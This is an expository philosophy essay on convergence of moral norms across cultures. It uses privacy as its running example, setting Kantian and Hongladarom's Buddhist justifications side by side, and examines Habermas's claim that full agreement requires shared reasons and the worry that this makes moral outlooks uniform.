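# Shared moral reasons across cultures and agreement for different reasons

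## What people can share when they agree on a value

People agree for different reasons, which philosophers also call convergence, when they accept the same norm but each justify it from their own tradition. A Buddhist monk and a liberal lawyer may both oppose a government that reads its citizens' letters, although they disagree about what a person is and why reading her letters is wrong. Philosophers dispute how much such agreement is worth. Some regard it as the ordinary way people of different cultures come to live under common rules. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that people fully agree on a norm only when they accept it for the same reasons. Critics suspect that this requirement would make cultures alike.

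"Sharing a value" can mean several things. In *Philosophical Foundations of Privacy* (2009), the Bangkok philosopher Soraj Hongladarom writes that people in Asia often do not treat their income or family history as private, while Westerners tend to keep such things from strangers. He admits that this contrast is a stereotype. Both groups, however, draw a line between the private and the public. In his view, whether privacy is a universal value depends on the level at which one looks.

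### Five things that two cultures may share

Two cultures may have in common:

- a word, such as "privacy" or a translation of it;
- a norm, which is a rule about what people must, may or must not do, and which one either accepts or rejects;
- a value, which is something people hold to be good or worth pursuing, and which they can rank above or below other goods;
- a reason (or ground), which is a consideration that a person takes to justify a norm or a value;
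- a way of judging reasons, which is the standard by which people decide whether a consideration counts and how heavily.

Each of these can be present without the next. Thais borrowed the English word "private" around the reign of King Rama V (1868–1910), according to Kitiyadisai's 2005 article on Thailand, *Privacy rights and protection*. They turned it into *pri-vade* and used it for casual clothes worn at home, as opposed to military uniform, but no rule about personal information came with it. Conversely, traditional Japanese had no word for privacy, but Japanese people kept customs that limited access to information, places and objects, according to studies that Brey draws on in *Is Information Ethics Culture-Relative?* (2007). Brey therefore looks for moral agreement in laws and in behaviour (what people avoid, condemn and feel ashamed of) as well as in vocabulary. Laws alone can mislead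 about moral agreement. Thailand passed an act in 1997 that recognised a right to privacy against state agencies, but eight years later Kitiyadisai still found officials who believed their rank entitled them to any personal data within their command.

People may also follow the same norm for the sake of different goods. Kitiyadisai explains that in Thailand, outsiders should not interfere in a family's quarrels, and that this restraint helps the family save face, or keep its standing with others. A neighbour in Amsterdam may follow the same rule without caring about face, because she values each person's freedom to run their own life. People can also share a value but disagree about the norm. Hongladarom (2021), in *Charles Ess's Pros Hen Ethical Pluralism*, describes an older Thai view that privacy is a good, but one that people enjoy in proportion to their rank. Someone who thinks that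 everyone has an equal right to privacy also values it, but rejects the rule that it should depend on rank.

Copyright shows how people can share a norm and a value without sharing a reason for them. *Intercultural Information Ethics* (Capurro, 2008), a survey of the field, summarises the legal scholar Dan Burk's work on the subject. American law protects creative work because, and only so far as, protection benefits the public, so a convincing case that the public does not benefit would be a case for abolishing protection. The European tradition protects the work as an expression of its author's personality. Supporters of the two traditions agree on protecting authors but would disagree about what could justify ending that protection.

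People can also share a reason but differ in how they judge reasons, and this last difference is easier to miss. Hongladarom and the American philosopher of computing James Moor both defend privacy on the ground that unchecked snooping gives the authorities an unfair advantage over citizens. According to Hongladarom, Moor gives this reason weight because privacy expresses security, which Moor considers one of a handful of core values found in every human group. Hongladarom gives it weight because privacy serves goals that people in a modern democracy happen to have. The discovery of a society indifferent to security would therefore weaken Moor's case but leave Hongladarom's largely unaffected.

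### Privacy and the argument from autonomy

Privacy is a useful running example because its defenders agree fairly closely on the norm but disagree sharply about what justifies it. The norm is roughly that officials, companies and private individuals must not collect or pass on information about someone's private life without that person's consent, unless they have a clear reason that the public can accept.

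The usual Western justification rests on autonomy, a person's capacity to make her own decisions. It owes much to Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher who held that rational beings are ends in themselves and that nobody may treat them merely as means. Hongladarom, who rejects the argument, sets it out fairly. In steps, it goes:

1. Human beings are autonomous moral agents, able to decide for themselves.
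2. Such agents deserve respect simply as human beings.
3. To watch someone constantly, or to gather facts about her life against her will, is to fail to respect her.
4. So others must leave her some private space.

The argument depends most on step 3. The information-ethics scholar Lucas Introna defends this step by arguing that people under observation tend to act as others wish rather than as they would choose. The ethicist Michael Meyer argues that an office where the boss monitored every conversation would feel more like a prison than a humane workplace, and that employees are more than parts of a machine for making profits.

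Hongladarom tests the argument on two cases. In one, people put cameras in their own bedrooms and broadcast to the world. In the other, an authority knows every detail of its citizens' lives, but it is wholly benevolent, never uses the information to harm them, and has their complete trust. Nobody in either case has any privacy, but everyone still makes their own decisions. He concludes that autonomy alone cannot ground a right to privacy, which also depends on how people relate to one another, especially on whether they can trust those who hold power. He suggests that inmates in a prison camp lose their dignity because the guards use their power unscrupulously, since people in a perfectly trusting community could live just as openly and keep theirs.

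Hongladarom considers a defender of autonomy's reply that the people in these cases still have the right but aren't using it. The woman with the camera, for example, can switch it off tomorrow. He accepts this difference but gives it little weight, because a right nobody ever exercises is hardly different from no right at all, and people could devise privacy rights if the authority turned bad. This seems too quick. His argument needs to show that a person can be autonomous while others decide, without asking her, what they will see. His cases show only that she can be autonomous while others see everything. On this view, the intrusion itself is wrong. A stranger who secretly read someone's diary would wrong her even if the stranger learned nothing of interest and told no one.

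### Hongladarom's Buddhist argument

Hongladarom starts from the Buddhist doctrine of no-self. In *The Questions of Milinda*, an early Buddhist dialogue, the king supposes that a "living principle" inside each person sees through the eyes and hears through the ears, much as people in a palace look out of whichever window they like. The monk Nagasena replies that such an occupant should also be able to see through the ear, which it cannot do. Sight arises from eyes and visible forms, the other senses work similarly, and no further owner of the experiences is found.

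Hongladarom argues that Buddhists can accept privacy even though they deny that there is a self for it to belong to. He relies on the doctrine of two truths, which he takes from Nagarjuna, a philosopher who lived around the second century. Conventional truth is the truth of everyday language, and ultimate truth is what remains after analysis. "I weigh 76 kilograms" can be conventionally true even if the speaker has no permanent self. Persons exist in this conventional sense, so they can have privacy. The doctrine does rule out an inborn right that belongs to an independently existing self. Kitiyadisai reports a similar view among Thai Buddhists, who see rights as man-made conventions, useful for getting on with life and for personal development.

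Hongladarom justifies privacy by what it does, rather than by an inborn right. When he wrote, the Thai government was issuing identity cards with a microchip that could store large amounts of data, possibly including health records, and Thailand had no specific law on personal information. Officials could use such a database against ethnic minorities or people prone to expensive illnesses. Privacy limits what the powerful can learn and so what they can do. Democracy depends on privacy because citizens cannot take part as equals if the government has unfair power over them.

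A secular reader could accept nearly all of this so far, but the account of motives is more distinctively Buddhist. According to Capurro, Hongladarom traced violations of privacy to three "mental defilements" (greed, anger and delusion) in a 2007 chapter, and named love and compassion as the antidote. Wong (2009), in *What Should We Share?*, describes the same chapter as treating privacy as a protection against human evils such as greed for power and material gain. Compassion is linked to no-self because a person who sees no ultimate separation between herself and others also sees that they want to escape suffering just as she does. Hongladarom argues that employers and employees who were compassionate towards each other would have no use for surveillance devices. A Buddha can read every mind but wishes nobody harm and so threatens no one, and from a Buddha's point of view privacy "just makes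 no sense whatsoever".

An obvious objection is that privacy is then valuable only as a means, and loses its value wherever the goals it serves lapse or something else serves them better. Hongladarom replies that the mind constructs the distinction between intrinsic and instrumental value, and that all values are tools. Even if he is right, one can still ask what happens to the value of privacy when circumstances change. His own remarks suggest that the answer may vary. In an interview with the Buddhist magazine Tricycle (2021), he called respect for privacy a "skillful means", a term for the Buddha's practice of fitting his teaching to each pupil, and said that the end result should be the same as on the Kantian theory. He also allowed that companies might acceptably collect their users' data if they could show that this did no harm and improved the users' welfare, which he thought hard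 to show.

In practice, though, the overlap is large. Hongladarom makes three recommendations for genetic databases, all of which a Kantian would probably accept: a ban on discrimination, a right for donors to withdraw their material unless it is fully anonymous, and a say for donors in the direction of research.

### Whose reasons they are

Autonomy can't safely be called the Western reason for privacy, nor the guard against greed the Buddhist or Thai one. Hongladarom's argument from democracy has a close counterpart in the work of the American political scientist Priscilla Regan, whom he cites with approval. Buddhists also disagree among themselves as well as with outsiders. Brey cites scholars, including Kitiyadisai, who find the Buddhist idea of the self at odds with Western notions of privacy, while Hongladarom uses the same idea to defend privacy. Capurro also reports a caution from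 the media scholar Pirongrong Ramasoota Rananand that classical teaching may not match how relatively secular Thai Buddhists behave today.

Wong generalises the point. In Western ethics, a utilitarian, who judges acts by their effects on welfare, may support a norm that a believer in strict duties rejects. Confucianism has competing schools, and Chinese culture also includes Daoist and Zen traditions. Wong uses this diversity to criticise the whole idea of sharing norms while justifying them differently. Reasons also change over time. Hongladarom sees the Thai youth protests of 2020 as a sign that younger people want a more equal society, and he expects them to see privacy as everyone's right and no longer as a privilege of rank. "The reasons of a culture" is therefore shorthand for the reasons that some of its members, at some time, draw from a tradition available to them.

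### Pluralism, relativism and uniformity

Pluralism here means that several reasonable moral outlooks persist and do not reduce to one. Relativism is the view that moral judgments are true or justified only relative to a culture or framework. Uniformity means that outlooks have become alike, and it comes in degrees. People may share norms but hold them for different reasons, or they may have come to share norms, reasons and even ways of judging reasons.

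Brey's discussion helps to show why pluralists need not be relativists, as they are often accused of being. Anthropologists can check whether societies differ deeply over, say, polygamy. Relativism is the further claim that "polygamy is wrong" is true in one society and false in another. Observed disagreement can't establish that claim about moral truth, since one of the societies may simply be mistaken. Pluralism adds to the observed disagreement the claim that several of the outlooks are reasonable. But reasonable people can be wrong, can each be right about part of a matter, or can reach one sound norm by several sound routes, as the Kantian and the Buddhist may have done with privacy. Pluralists can also still call some outlooks unreasonable.

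Hongladarom illustrates this with the Indian parable of the blind men who each touch one part of an elephant and quarrel over whether it resembles a tree, a fan or a snake. Their reports differ, but they are all touching the same animal, and some reports about it would be unacceptable. He therefore excludes from pluralism those who appeal to cultural difference to excuse repression. This limit is less secure than the parable suggests, because he takes the elephant to be the set of norms that prevails in today's globalised world, and he concedes that a liberal and a hierarchical society might each have its own endpoint. If the hierarchical society had come to dominate the world, his view would presumably imply that outlooks should converge on privacy as a privilege of rank. A pluralist who wants to call this a mistake needs a firmer standard than prevailing agreement.

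The difference matters for what people can say to one another. Wong thinks that if relativism were true, it would make no sense to condemn conduct in another culture. That is probably too strong, since a relativist can still condemn it by her own standards. But she cannot tell people in that culture that they have made an error which they, too, have reason to correct. Moral dialogue consists largely of attempts to do this, in which people offer one another reasons about what is right and treat the reasons they hear as ones that might change their own minds. A Kantian and a Buddhist who both accept the privacy norm can clearly draft a law together. It is less clear whether they can have this kind of dialogue without also agreeing on the reasons for the norm, since each rejects the other's central premise about whether an enduring self exists.

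## Habermas's argument that agreement requires the same reasons

Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) was a leading philosopher and social theorist in post-war Germany and took part in its public debates for most of his life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, news of the Nazi atrocities shook him as a teenager. In his mature work, he looked to ordinary conversation, where people ask one another for reasons, to find a standard for criticizing society.

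On his view, a Kantian and a Buddhist who accept the privacy norm for different reasons have not fully agreed. He reaches this conclusion from an account of what it is to understand speech. Suppose that a liberal lawyer tells a Buddhist monk: "Officials must not pass on a citizen's health records without her consent." The argument then goes:

1. To understand an utterance is to know what would make it acceptable. The monk understands the lawyer only if he knows what would have to hold for him to say yes to her.
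2. What would make it acceptable is the reasons that the speaker could give for it. By speaking, the lawyer vouches that she could defend the rule if someone challenged it. She would say that citizens are autonomous and deserve respect.
3. Nobody can grasp reasons as reasons without judging them. The monk cannot just note that the lawyer appeals to autonomy, as he might note her accent. To see why autonomy should count in favour of the rule, he has to consider whether it does.
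4. Whoever claims that something is true or right makes that claim to everyone, and makes it good only when all accept it for the same reasons. The lawyer does not mean that the rule suits lawyers. If the monk accepts it only because it restrains greedy officials, and each of them thinks the other's reason unsound, she has not yet shown him that she is right.

Habermas set out the first three steps in *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1984) and stated the fourth most fully in a 1996 essay.

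### From meaning to reasons

The first step builds on an idea of the British philosopher Michael Dummett. Many philosophers had held that people understand a sentence when they know the conditions under which it would be true. Dummett objected that for many sentences nobody can find out whether those conditions hold. Perhaps nobody can now establish, for example, whether "No official read this file before 1950" is true, but anyone who understands the sentence knows what would justify asserting it, such as an unbroken seal. Habermas extended the idea from assertions to everything people do with words, so that understanding a promise, a request or a command means knowing what reasons the speaker could give for it.

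Habermas called what a speaker vouches for a validity claim, and he held that speakers make three such claims with every utterance: that what they state or presuppose is true, that it is right by norms that deserve recognition, and that they mean it. The monk can therefore reply to the lawyer that the ministry keeps no health records, that officials have every right to share them, or that she is insincere because her own firm sells such data. If they want to settle the matter without bargaining or breaking off, they have to engage in the kind of argument Habermas called discourse. Its participants aim only to find out whether the disputed claim holds, and they let only the better argument decide.

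Steinhoff (2009), in *The Philosophy of Jürgen Habermas*, uses a series of examples to reject the link between meaning and reasons. A boss says "Please bring me a coffee", and his secretary refuses because she believes that only a clause in her contract could justify the demand. After they argue, she accepts that custom and his position give him the right to ask. She understood him from the start, which is why she refused, even though she had the wrong reasons in mind. So a hearer can understand an utterance without knowing the specific reasons that would justify it. Knowing only the general kind of reason is not enough, since "moral reasons and reasons of custom" would fit almost anything anyone says. Even knowing the exact reasons may not be enough. Someone who phones a theatre to find out whether it has tickets left can ask a question, make a request or express a wish, and would defend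 all three in the same way.

Steinhoff also argues that the theory is circular. Someone who hears "Close the window!" has to know whether it is a command or a request before she can tell which reasons would support it. But on Habermas's account, she needs to know those reasons to tell which it is.

A defender of Habermas can drop the claim that understanding an utterance consists in knowing the reasons for it. The argument needs only the weaker claim that understanding requires some grasp of those reasons, which the theatre case does not undermine. The circularity is also less of a problem than it seems, because hearers work out the kind of utterance and the reasons for it together, from the tone, the setting and who is speaking. Habermas himself tells interpreters to look to the context for this knowledge.

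The coffee case is harder. Probably the best answer is that the secretary knew her boss was claiming authority over her and that only something that gave him authority could support that claim, though she was wrong about where his authority came from. In the same way, the monk understands the lawyer before she mentions autonomy, so long as he knows that she is claiming something on citizens' behalf that officials would have to respect. Meaning is still tied to reasons, but loosely, since a hearer needs only a rough idea of what would count in a norm's favour to understand it. He does not need to know the speaker's own reason, let alone share it.

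### Judging a reason and accepting it

Habermas developed the third step with social scientists in mind. An anthropologist can record from the outside how often villagers lock their doors, but he argues that she cannot study their reasons that way, because to understand reasons is to understand "why they are or are not sound". A reason is something that supports a conclusion. When she describes it as support, she has already begun to ask how well it supports the conclusion, which makes her a participant even if she meant only to observe.

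Habermas can grant that a person may understand a reason without accepting it. The monk can follow the lawyer's whole argument and still think that it rests on a false belief in an enduring self. Habermas says that people understand why reasons are *or are not* sound, and he counts "no" and abstention among the ways in which participants respond. The third step requires the monk to weigh the lawyer's reason, and he can do that and still judge it unsound.

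Even this weaker claim may go too far. A scholar of religion might trace how the doctrine of no-self leads to compassion, and how compassion leads to respect for other people's secrets, without any view on whether the doctrine is true. Habermas could reply that she has still judged the connection between these ideas, and that she could not have recognised it without a standard for what follows from what. That seems right, and it matters for dialogue between cultures, because it means that people who understand each other's moral arguments already share part of a way of judging reasons. But this is far from showing that they must accept the same reasons, so Habermas's conclusion depends almost entirely on the fourth step.

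### Strict agreement and mutual understanding

For years Habermas used "reaching understanding" both for grasping what someone says and for agreeing with it, and critics complained that he conflated the two. The German word *Verständigung* makes this easy to do. Steinhoff points out that it ordinarily means communication, or the understanding two parties reach when they compromise, and not agreement in Habermas's demanding sense.

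In a 1996 essay included in *On the Pragmatics of Communication*, Habermas (1998) distinguished strict agreement (*Einverständnis*) from mutual understanding (*Verständigung*, now in a weaker sense). Strict agreement exists only if the participants can accept a validity claim for the same reasons. Mutual understanding can also come about when one person sees that another has good reasons, given her preferences and circumstances, for what she intends to do, even if he does not adopt those reasons himself. Habermas calls these reasons actor-relative because they are good reasons only for someone with the speaker's aims, whereas actor-independent reasons count for anyone.

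One of Habermas's examples is the announcement "I will sign the contract tomorrow in Tokyo." A hearer might answer that the speaker is joking, or that the time difference makes the trip impossible. Once she has shown him that she is serious and that her plan can work, he can count on her to sign, even if he would rather she didn't. If he objects instead that she lacks the legal authority, he is treating her words as an official act, and she can answer him only with reasons that hold for both of them. The same distinction applies to a demand for money. A bare "Give me the money" makes sense if the speaker thinks she can reward or punish the hearer. A creditor who says it appeals to a debt, and the hearer can reply that he owes her nothing.

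Habermas bases his distinction between weak and strong communicative action on cases like these. In communicative action, people coordinate their plans by talking openly, without deceiving or manipulating one another. In the weak form, they rely on each other's sincerity and on the truth of what they say, but each pursues goals that the others need not approve. In the strong form, they also hold one another to norms, so they can argue about which goals are legitimate. The strong form presupposes autonomy, meaning the capacity to bind one's own will because one sees that a norm is right. This idea of autonomy is Kantian, but Hongladarom's monk could accept it as a conventional truth about persons.

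Weak and strong communicative action do not line up exactly with mutual understanding and strict agreement, because people can strictly agree about facts without sharing any norms:

| What the speaker says | Reasons that count | What the parties can reach | Kind of communicative action |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The new identity cards store health records." | The same for everyone | Strict agreement | Weak, or strong if the parties also hold one another to norms |
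| "I will delete your file tomorrow." | Good for the speaker, given her aims | Mutual understanding | Weak |
| "Officials must not pass on your file." | The same for everyone in the social world that the norm governs | Strict agreement | Strong |

The lawyer and the monk do not clearly fit into this table. Both say that officials *must not* pass on the file, which is more than announcing a plan, but they accept this for different reasons. Habermas defines the weaker kind of understanding for announcements and simple demands, so applying it to a norm extends his account. The extension seems natural enough, since the lawyer can see why the monk, given his beliefs, opposes the sharing of records, and she can rely on him to keep opposing it. On Habermas's terms, though, this would give them a dependable basis for working together but leave their argument about whether the norm is right unfinished.

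### Why the reasons must be the same

Habermas argues that agreement requires the same reasons, even if each person already has a sufficient reason to accept the claim. Suppose an engineer declares a bridge safe because of load calculations, and an astrologer declares it safe because of the position of Saturn. Each thinks the other's reason worthless. Both will cross the bridge, but neither has shown the other that it will hold. According to Habermas, people who agree in this way have not accepted the truth claim as such, and the question stays open until they find reasons that could convince anyone. He applies the same requirement to norms, which people can vindicate only with reasons that are the same for all members of the social world concerned.

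Habermas denies that people have agreed when they hold different reasons and know that each reason is good only for the person who holds it. This does not rule out agreement between two mathematicians who know a theorem by different proofs, because each would accept the other's proof on reading it. The lawyer and the monk are closer to the engineer and the astrologer, because the monk rejects the enduring self that he thinks her argument depends on, and she rejects his denial of it.

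The lawyer and the monk can still share some reasons. Both can fear, as Hongladarom does, that officials might use health records against minorities and the sick. If both accept the norm for that reason, whether they strictly agree depends on how finely one counts reasons. They share the reason that the norm stops officials from abusing their power. But if asked why abuse is bad, the lawyer would appeal to the dignity of autonomous agents and the monk to the suffering that greed causes.

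Habermas's definition of strict agreement does not specify how many of the underlying reasons people must share. If they must share all of them, hardly any two people strictly agree on anything, including most pairs of Kantians. If they need to share only the first reason that both sides find sufficient, strict agreement between cultures is fairly common, and the demand is much less severe than it looks. His wording suits the second reading better, because he asks for reasons that make a claim acceptable to all "in principle" and does not ask for a common philosophy behind them. On this reading, however, shared reasons may hide deep differences about why they are reasons at all.

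It also matters who has to share the reasons. Steinhoff observes that communicative action can be selfish, depraved and even criminal, since people can plan a crime together with complete openness. Officials who sell health records, for example, might all agree to do so for the same reasons. Habermas's best answer is that if the officials claim the sales are right, they make that claim to the patients as well as to each other. Under his discourse principle, a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in argument. The officials' unanimity therefore doesn't justify the sales, and a whole culture's unanimity doesn't justify norms that affect outsiders or members whom nobody has consulted.

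### From facts to norms

The argument so far has treated norms as if they worked like factual claims, such as the one about the bridge. The philosopher Joseph Heath doubts that Dummett's idea carries over to norms. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his objection, Dummett's account is attractive because it helps explain how people understand sentences they have never heard before. They use a sentence's parts and the rules for combining them to work out when someone could assert the whole. The force of an utterance, which makes it a warning, a promise or an order, does not have parts that combine in this way. Perhaps, then, only the claim to truth helps fix what people mean. If so, the monk can understand the lawyer's prohibition by knowing what officials would do if they obeyed it and that she is forbidding the alternative. He doesn't need to know how she would justify it.

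In an earlier article, *What is a Validity Claim?*, Heath (1998) noted that Habermas had never defined "validity claim" precisely and had said only that truth is one kind and that rightness and sincerity are analogous to it. Heath argued that for the analogy to hold, rightness would need at least two features of truth. Valid inference would have to preserve rightness from premises to conclusion, as it does truth. Rightness would also have to be the central notion in a theory of what normative utterances mean.

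Rightness seems to carry over from general rules to particular ones through inference. If officials must not share health records, and a blood type is part of a health record, then they must not share a blood type. It is harder to make rightness the central concept in a theory of meaning, because people seem to understand prohibitions long before they know what would justify them. Habermas later said that truth was the model of validity and rightness merely an analogue. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry objects that he did not explain the basis for the analogy.

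Habermas himself points out a difference that poses a problem for his argument. When people argue about facts, he writes, reasons bring them to agreement, but when they argue about what someone ought to do, they usually start from an agreement they already have and draw their reasons from it. A story Steinhoff tells helps show why this matters, although he uses it to argue that people can come to an understanding without language. Two friends are out walking, and one wants to take a short cut across a meadow. The other gently turns his friend's head towards an angry bull, and they go back to the path together without a word. They agree for the same reason because both can see the bull, whereas the lawyer has nothing comparable to show the monk. Habermas accepts that norms, unlike the objects we state facts about, depend on the people who live under them. He adds that once people can no longer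 take their inherited values for granted, the norms they used to appeal to need justifying too.

Perhaps the best reply on Habermas's behalf is to give up the theory of meaning and keep the fourth step. On this view, someone who tells others what they must do is claiming authority over them and owes them reasons that they could accept too. This is plausible whatever the right account of meaning is. Heath (2001) moves partway in this direction by replacing Habermas's explanation of social order, which relied on the theory of speech acts, with an account in which following norms is a distinct type of rational action.

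However, this reply undermines Habermas's aim of showing that people commit themselves to the demand for shared reasons merely by speaking, which nobody can avoid. Without the theory of meaning, the demand is a moral view about what people owe one another. A person raised to accept rules on the word of elders or scripture could fully understand that view and reject it, and its defenders would then have to find reasons for it that she could share.

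### Compromise and consensus

In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), his main work on law and democracy, Habermas says that the parties to a compromise may each accept it for their own reasons, whereas a consensus requires the same reasons to persuade all of them. In the 1996 essay he adds that the very idea of a contest for the better argument implies that its goal is agreement, not compromise. Suppose the ministry wants to keep health records for ten years, a patients' group wants it to delete them at once, and they settle on five. The ministry accepts because it fears losing in parliament and the patients accept because they fear getting nothing, so neither has learned anything about how long the state may rightly keep the data.

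In *Legitimation Crisis* (1973), Habermas treated compromise as the fallback when people cannot justify a norm by interests that they all share, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry. But the contrast between consensus and compromise fits the lawyer and the monk badly. Zanetti's *Justice, Peace and Compromise* (2011) describes a compromise as a case in which the parties have failed to persuade one another and keep their own judgments, but accept an option that does not entirely convince them because the decision cannot wait. The lawyer and the monk are wholly convinced that officials must not pass on health records, and neither gave anything up to reach that view. Although their reasons differ, as in a bargain, they both believe in the result, as people do in a consensus.

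Habermas might answer that the justification matters, not how convinced anyone feels. The patients' group could, after all, come to feel attached to the five-year rule. On this view, the lawyer and the monk still lack a justification that either could offer the other. That is true if they can appeal only to autonomy and no-self, but it is less clear that this makes their agreement a kind of bargain. A bargainer has reason to ask for new terms if one side's interests change, whereas the monk would have no reason to drop the norm unless he changed his mind about greed and compassion.

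### Norms and values

Habermas asks people to share reasons for factual claims and norms, but not for all their values. He asks this for factual claims because they concern one objective world that is the same for everybody, and for norms because a norm binds everyone under it, whatever they prefer. For example, an official either may or may not pass on the file, and the answer applies to the patient, the official and the patient's relatives alike. Values can differ between communities. One community can rank privacy above family loyalty while another does the reverse, and in Habermas's view neither need be mistaken.

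Habermas (1998) traces this division to religion's loss of authority. While people believed in a divine plan of salvation, he argues, the right way to act and the good way to live belonged together, but afterwards they became separate questions. He calls questions about the good life "ethical" and assigns them to discourses of self-clarification, in which people try to understand who they are and how they want to live. He reserves "moral" for questions about what is right, on which he expects people from different communities to find reasons in common.

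Habermas therefore has no objection if Thais care more than the Dutch about saving face. He would object only if someone gave saving face as the entire justification for a rule to people who don't care about face. His demand is much narrower than requiring cultures to share their values.

This distinction is hard to maintain, however, because people often justify norms by their values. The lawyer values the freedom to run one's own life, while the monk values freedom from greed. If they are allowed to differ about these goods, they will probably keep differing about why officials must not read the file. Habermas responds by giving values a different role in the argument. In a later version of his universalization principle, the test of a moral norm, he asks whether everyone could jointly accept the norm's effects on each person's interests and values. Values are then something the norm might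 help or harm, rather than its justification. The lawyer and the monk could agree that people with very different ideas of a good life all have an interest in not being at the mercy of officials.

Habermas's own usage is less consistent than this. In the 1996 essay he often writes of "norms and values" together, and he describes people in strong communicative action as sharing value orientations that bind their wills. The most charitable reading is probably that values can bind the members of a community as long as they share them, but do not give those members a claim on outsiders. Two Thai villagers who both care about face could settle a quarrel by appealing to it. If they wanted the same rule to bind a Dutch neighbour, they would have to give her a different reason.

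## Whether requiring shared reasons makes moral outlooks uniform

Thai villagers who cannot appeal to face might ask a Dutch neighbour to stay out of other families' quarrels because meddling makes them worse. If they come to rely on that reason themselves, they justify the rule a little more as she does. Critics fear that if people everywhere argued like this about every norm, their moral outlooks would end up the same. The objection goes:

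1. People fully agree on a norm only if they accept it for the same reasons.
2. People get their reasons from traditions. A consideration counts for someone because of other things she believes, and she learned most of these from the people who brought her up and taught her.
3. So people from different traditions share a reason only where they have learned the same relevant beliefs.
4. So they can fully agree only as far as their traditions are alike or become alike.
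5. It would be a loss if their traditions became alike.

Taken literally, step 4 is harmless, because sharing one reason makes people alike in only one respect. The objection becomes serious if sharing that reason makes them alike in other respects too. The monk would have to believe in an enduring self to adopt the lawyer's argument from autonomy, as he understands it, and that belief would disrupt his views on suffering, compassion and much else. But he could adopt her fear that officials will misuse health records without changing his other views.

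It is also a serious problem if the same people always have to change. Vallier (2010) makes this point about the citizens of a single state in *Convergence and Consensus in Public Reason*. He argues that if only shared reasons can justify laws, religious communities suffer discrimination, and even the practice of exempting believers from some laws is in danger. For example, a Sikh who asks to ride a motorcycle in a turban instead of a helmet appeals to a reason that most other riders don't have. Secular riders seldom face this difficulty because they already give their reasons in terms most people use.

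### A few norms, not whole ways of life

Habermas can answer that he requires shared reasons only for norms that bind everyone, and lets people differ about what makes a life good. He did not expect such differences to disappear. *Intercultural Dialogue and the Universal Claims of Post-Metaphysical Reason*, a review of his late history of philosophy, finds no claim there that other cultures will follow the West's path. People everywhere have to cope with modern technology, bureaucracy and capitalism, but they interpret these through very different religious traditions. Requiring shared reasons could still make moral outlooks more uniform, even if Habermas did not expect it to.

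To use this answer, people must separate questions about what is right from questions about how to live. A monk who keeps a patient's secrets as part of his path to liberation treats these as one question. He can learn to separate them when he argues with outsiders, but he then adopts a way of organising moral thought that, by Habermas's own account, developed as religion lost its authority. Habermas admits that the separation removes the hope of salvation as a motive for doing what is right, and that nothing secular can replace it. So people could meet his demand and keep their ideas of a good life, but some of them would have to connect their duties less closely to those ideas.

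### Reasons that people could accept

A defender of shared reasons can also point out that nobody has to hold them already. According to Billingham, in *Convergence Justifications Within Political Liberalism*, theorists who want laws to rest on reasons that citizens "can accept" agree that they mean reasons citizens would accept if they were better informed or reasoned more carefully, rather than reasons they accept now. Philosophers call this idealising citizens.

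It is hard to decide how far to idealise citizens when asking which reasons they share. *Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism’s Accessibility Requirement* sets out Vallier's argument that there are few shared reasons at any level of idealisation. Among citizens roughly as they are, there is no reason for any law that everyone accepts. Citizens imagined without their ignorance, bad logic and ill will would still disagree, because evidence is complex, concepts are vague and people weigh competing considerations differently.

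A philosopher can get more agreement by imagining people who already share certain views. The political philosopher Jonathan Quong wants laws to be justifiable to a hypothetical group whose members all see society as fair cooperation between free and equal citizens. They share many reasons because Quong defines them as alike in the ways that matter. Real people don't have to become more alike, but the objections of anyone who differs from the imagined citizens no longer count.

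Habermas tries to avoid this by requiring real people to do the arguing. In *Communicative Ethics* (1998), he asks participants to take up everyone else's standpoint in turn and check that the norm is acceptable from each. The lawyer cannot do this in her head on the monk's behalf, since she would probably imagine a monk who thinks like a lawyer. This protects differences at the start of a discussion, but if the discussion succeeds, the participants still end up holding the same reason.

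Whether this likeness is a loss depends on how it came about. Mathematicians in Bangkok and Amsterdam accept the same proofs, and nobody wants more diversity there. It would be different if the monk gave in because the lawyer's organisation paid for his monastery, or if the lawyer never had to reconsider anything herself. Step 5 of the objection is therefore too broad. Likeness seems worth resisting only when it results from pressure or from concessions by one side alone. Habermas's rules for discourse forbid the pressure, at least in theory.

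### Shared standards and additional reasons

Perhaps people need to share only their standards for judging reasons. Two doctors with the same training can disagree about surgery after looking at the same scan, yet each can see the other's recommendation as competent. A Kantian and a Buddhist might likewise agree that a moral argument should be factually accurate and take account of everyone it affects, but still prefer different arguments.

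*Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism's Accessibility Requirement* takes up a limit to this idea that the American philosopher Gerald Gaus noticed. People can share a list of values, a rough order of priority among them, or exact rates for trading one off against another. If they share the exact rates and the facts, they have nothing left to disagree about, and sharing standards is the same as sharing reasons. So the shared standards have to be fairly abstract to leave room for difference. Abstract standards make the demand much easier for people of different cultures to meet, but it is no longer Habermas's demand, since people can meet it and still accept different arguments.

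We can accept his demand and still reply that people can add a shared reason to the ones they already have. The monk can come to oppose the sharing of health records because officials would use them against the sick, while still opposing it because greed causes suffering. His outlook then overlaps more with the lawyer's, but he keeps his original reason. If people can do this, step 4 does not lead to the loss feared in step 5.

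The difficulty comes when the shared reason stops applying but someone's own reason still does. Suppose the ministry sets up an inspectorate so strict that officials can no longer misuse the records. The shared reason lapses, but the monk thinks gathering other people's secrets still feeds the officials' greed. If he may not bring this up in the common argument, his own reason can't help justify the norm to others. But if he may, the shared reason was never the whole basis of the agreement. Someone who holds two reasons for a norm therefore needs to explain how they relate.

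### Three tests for a reason

Philosophers have distinguished degrees of sharing reasons mostly in debates about law. Public reason liberals hold that the state may coerce people only under laws that those people have reason to accept. Some defend a consensus view and want citizens to share something in their reasoning, while others defend a convergence view, which lets citizens accept a law for entirely different reasons.

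Vallier divided the field more finely by distinguishing a reason from the standards by which people evaluate it. In his terms, as *Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism’s Accessibility Requirement* reports them, a person's reason is:

- shareable if members of the public regard it as justified for every one of them, by standards they have in common;
- accessible if they regard it as justified for her, by standards they have in common;
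- intelligible if they regard it as justified for her, by her own standards.

Regarding a reason as justified for someone means finding that she makes no gross error in holding it. She might make such an error by ignoring a clear counterexample or by treating a sufficient condition as a necessary one. The standards for judging these errors include rules of evidence and inference as well as moral principles.

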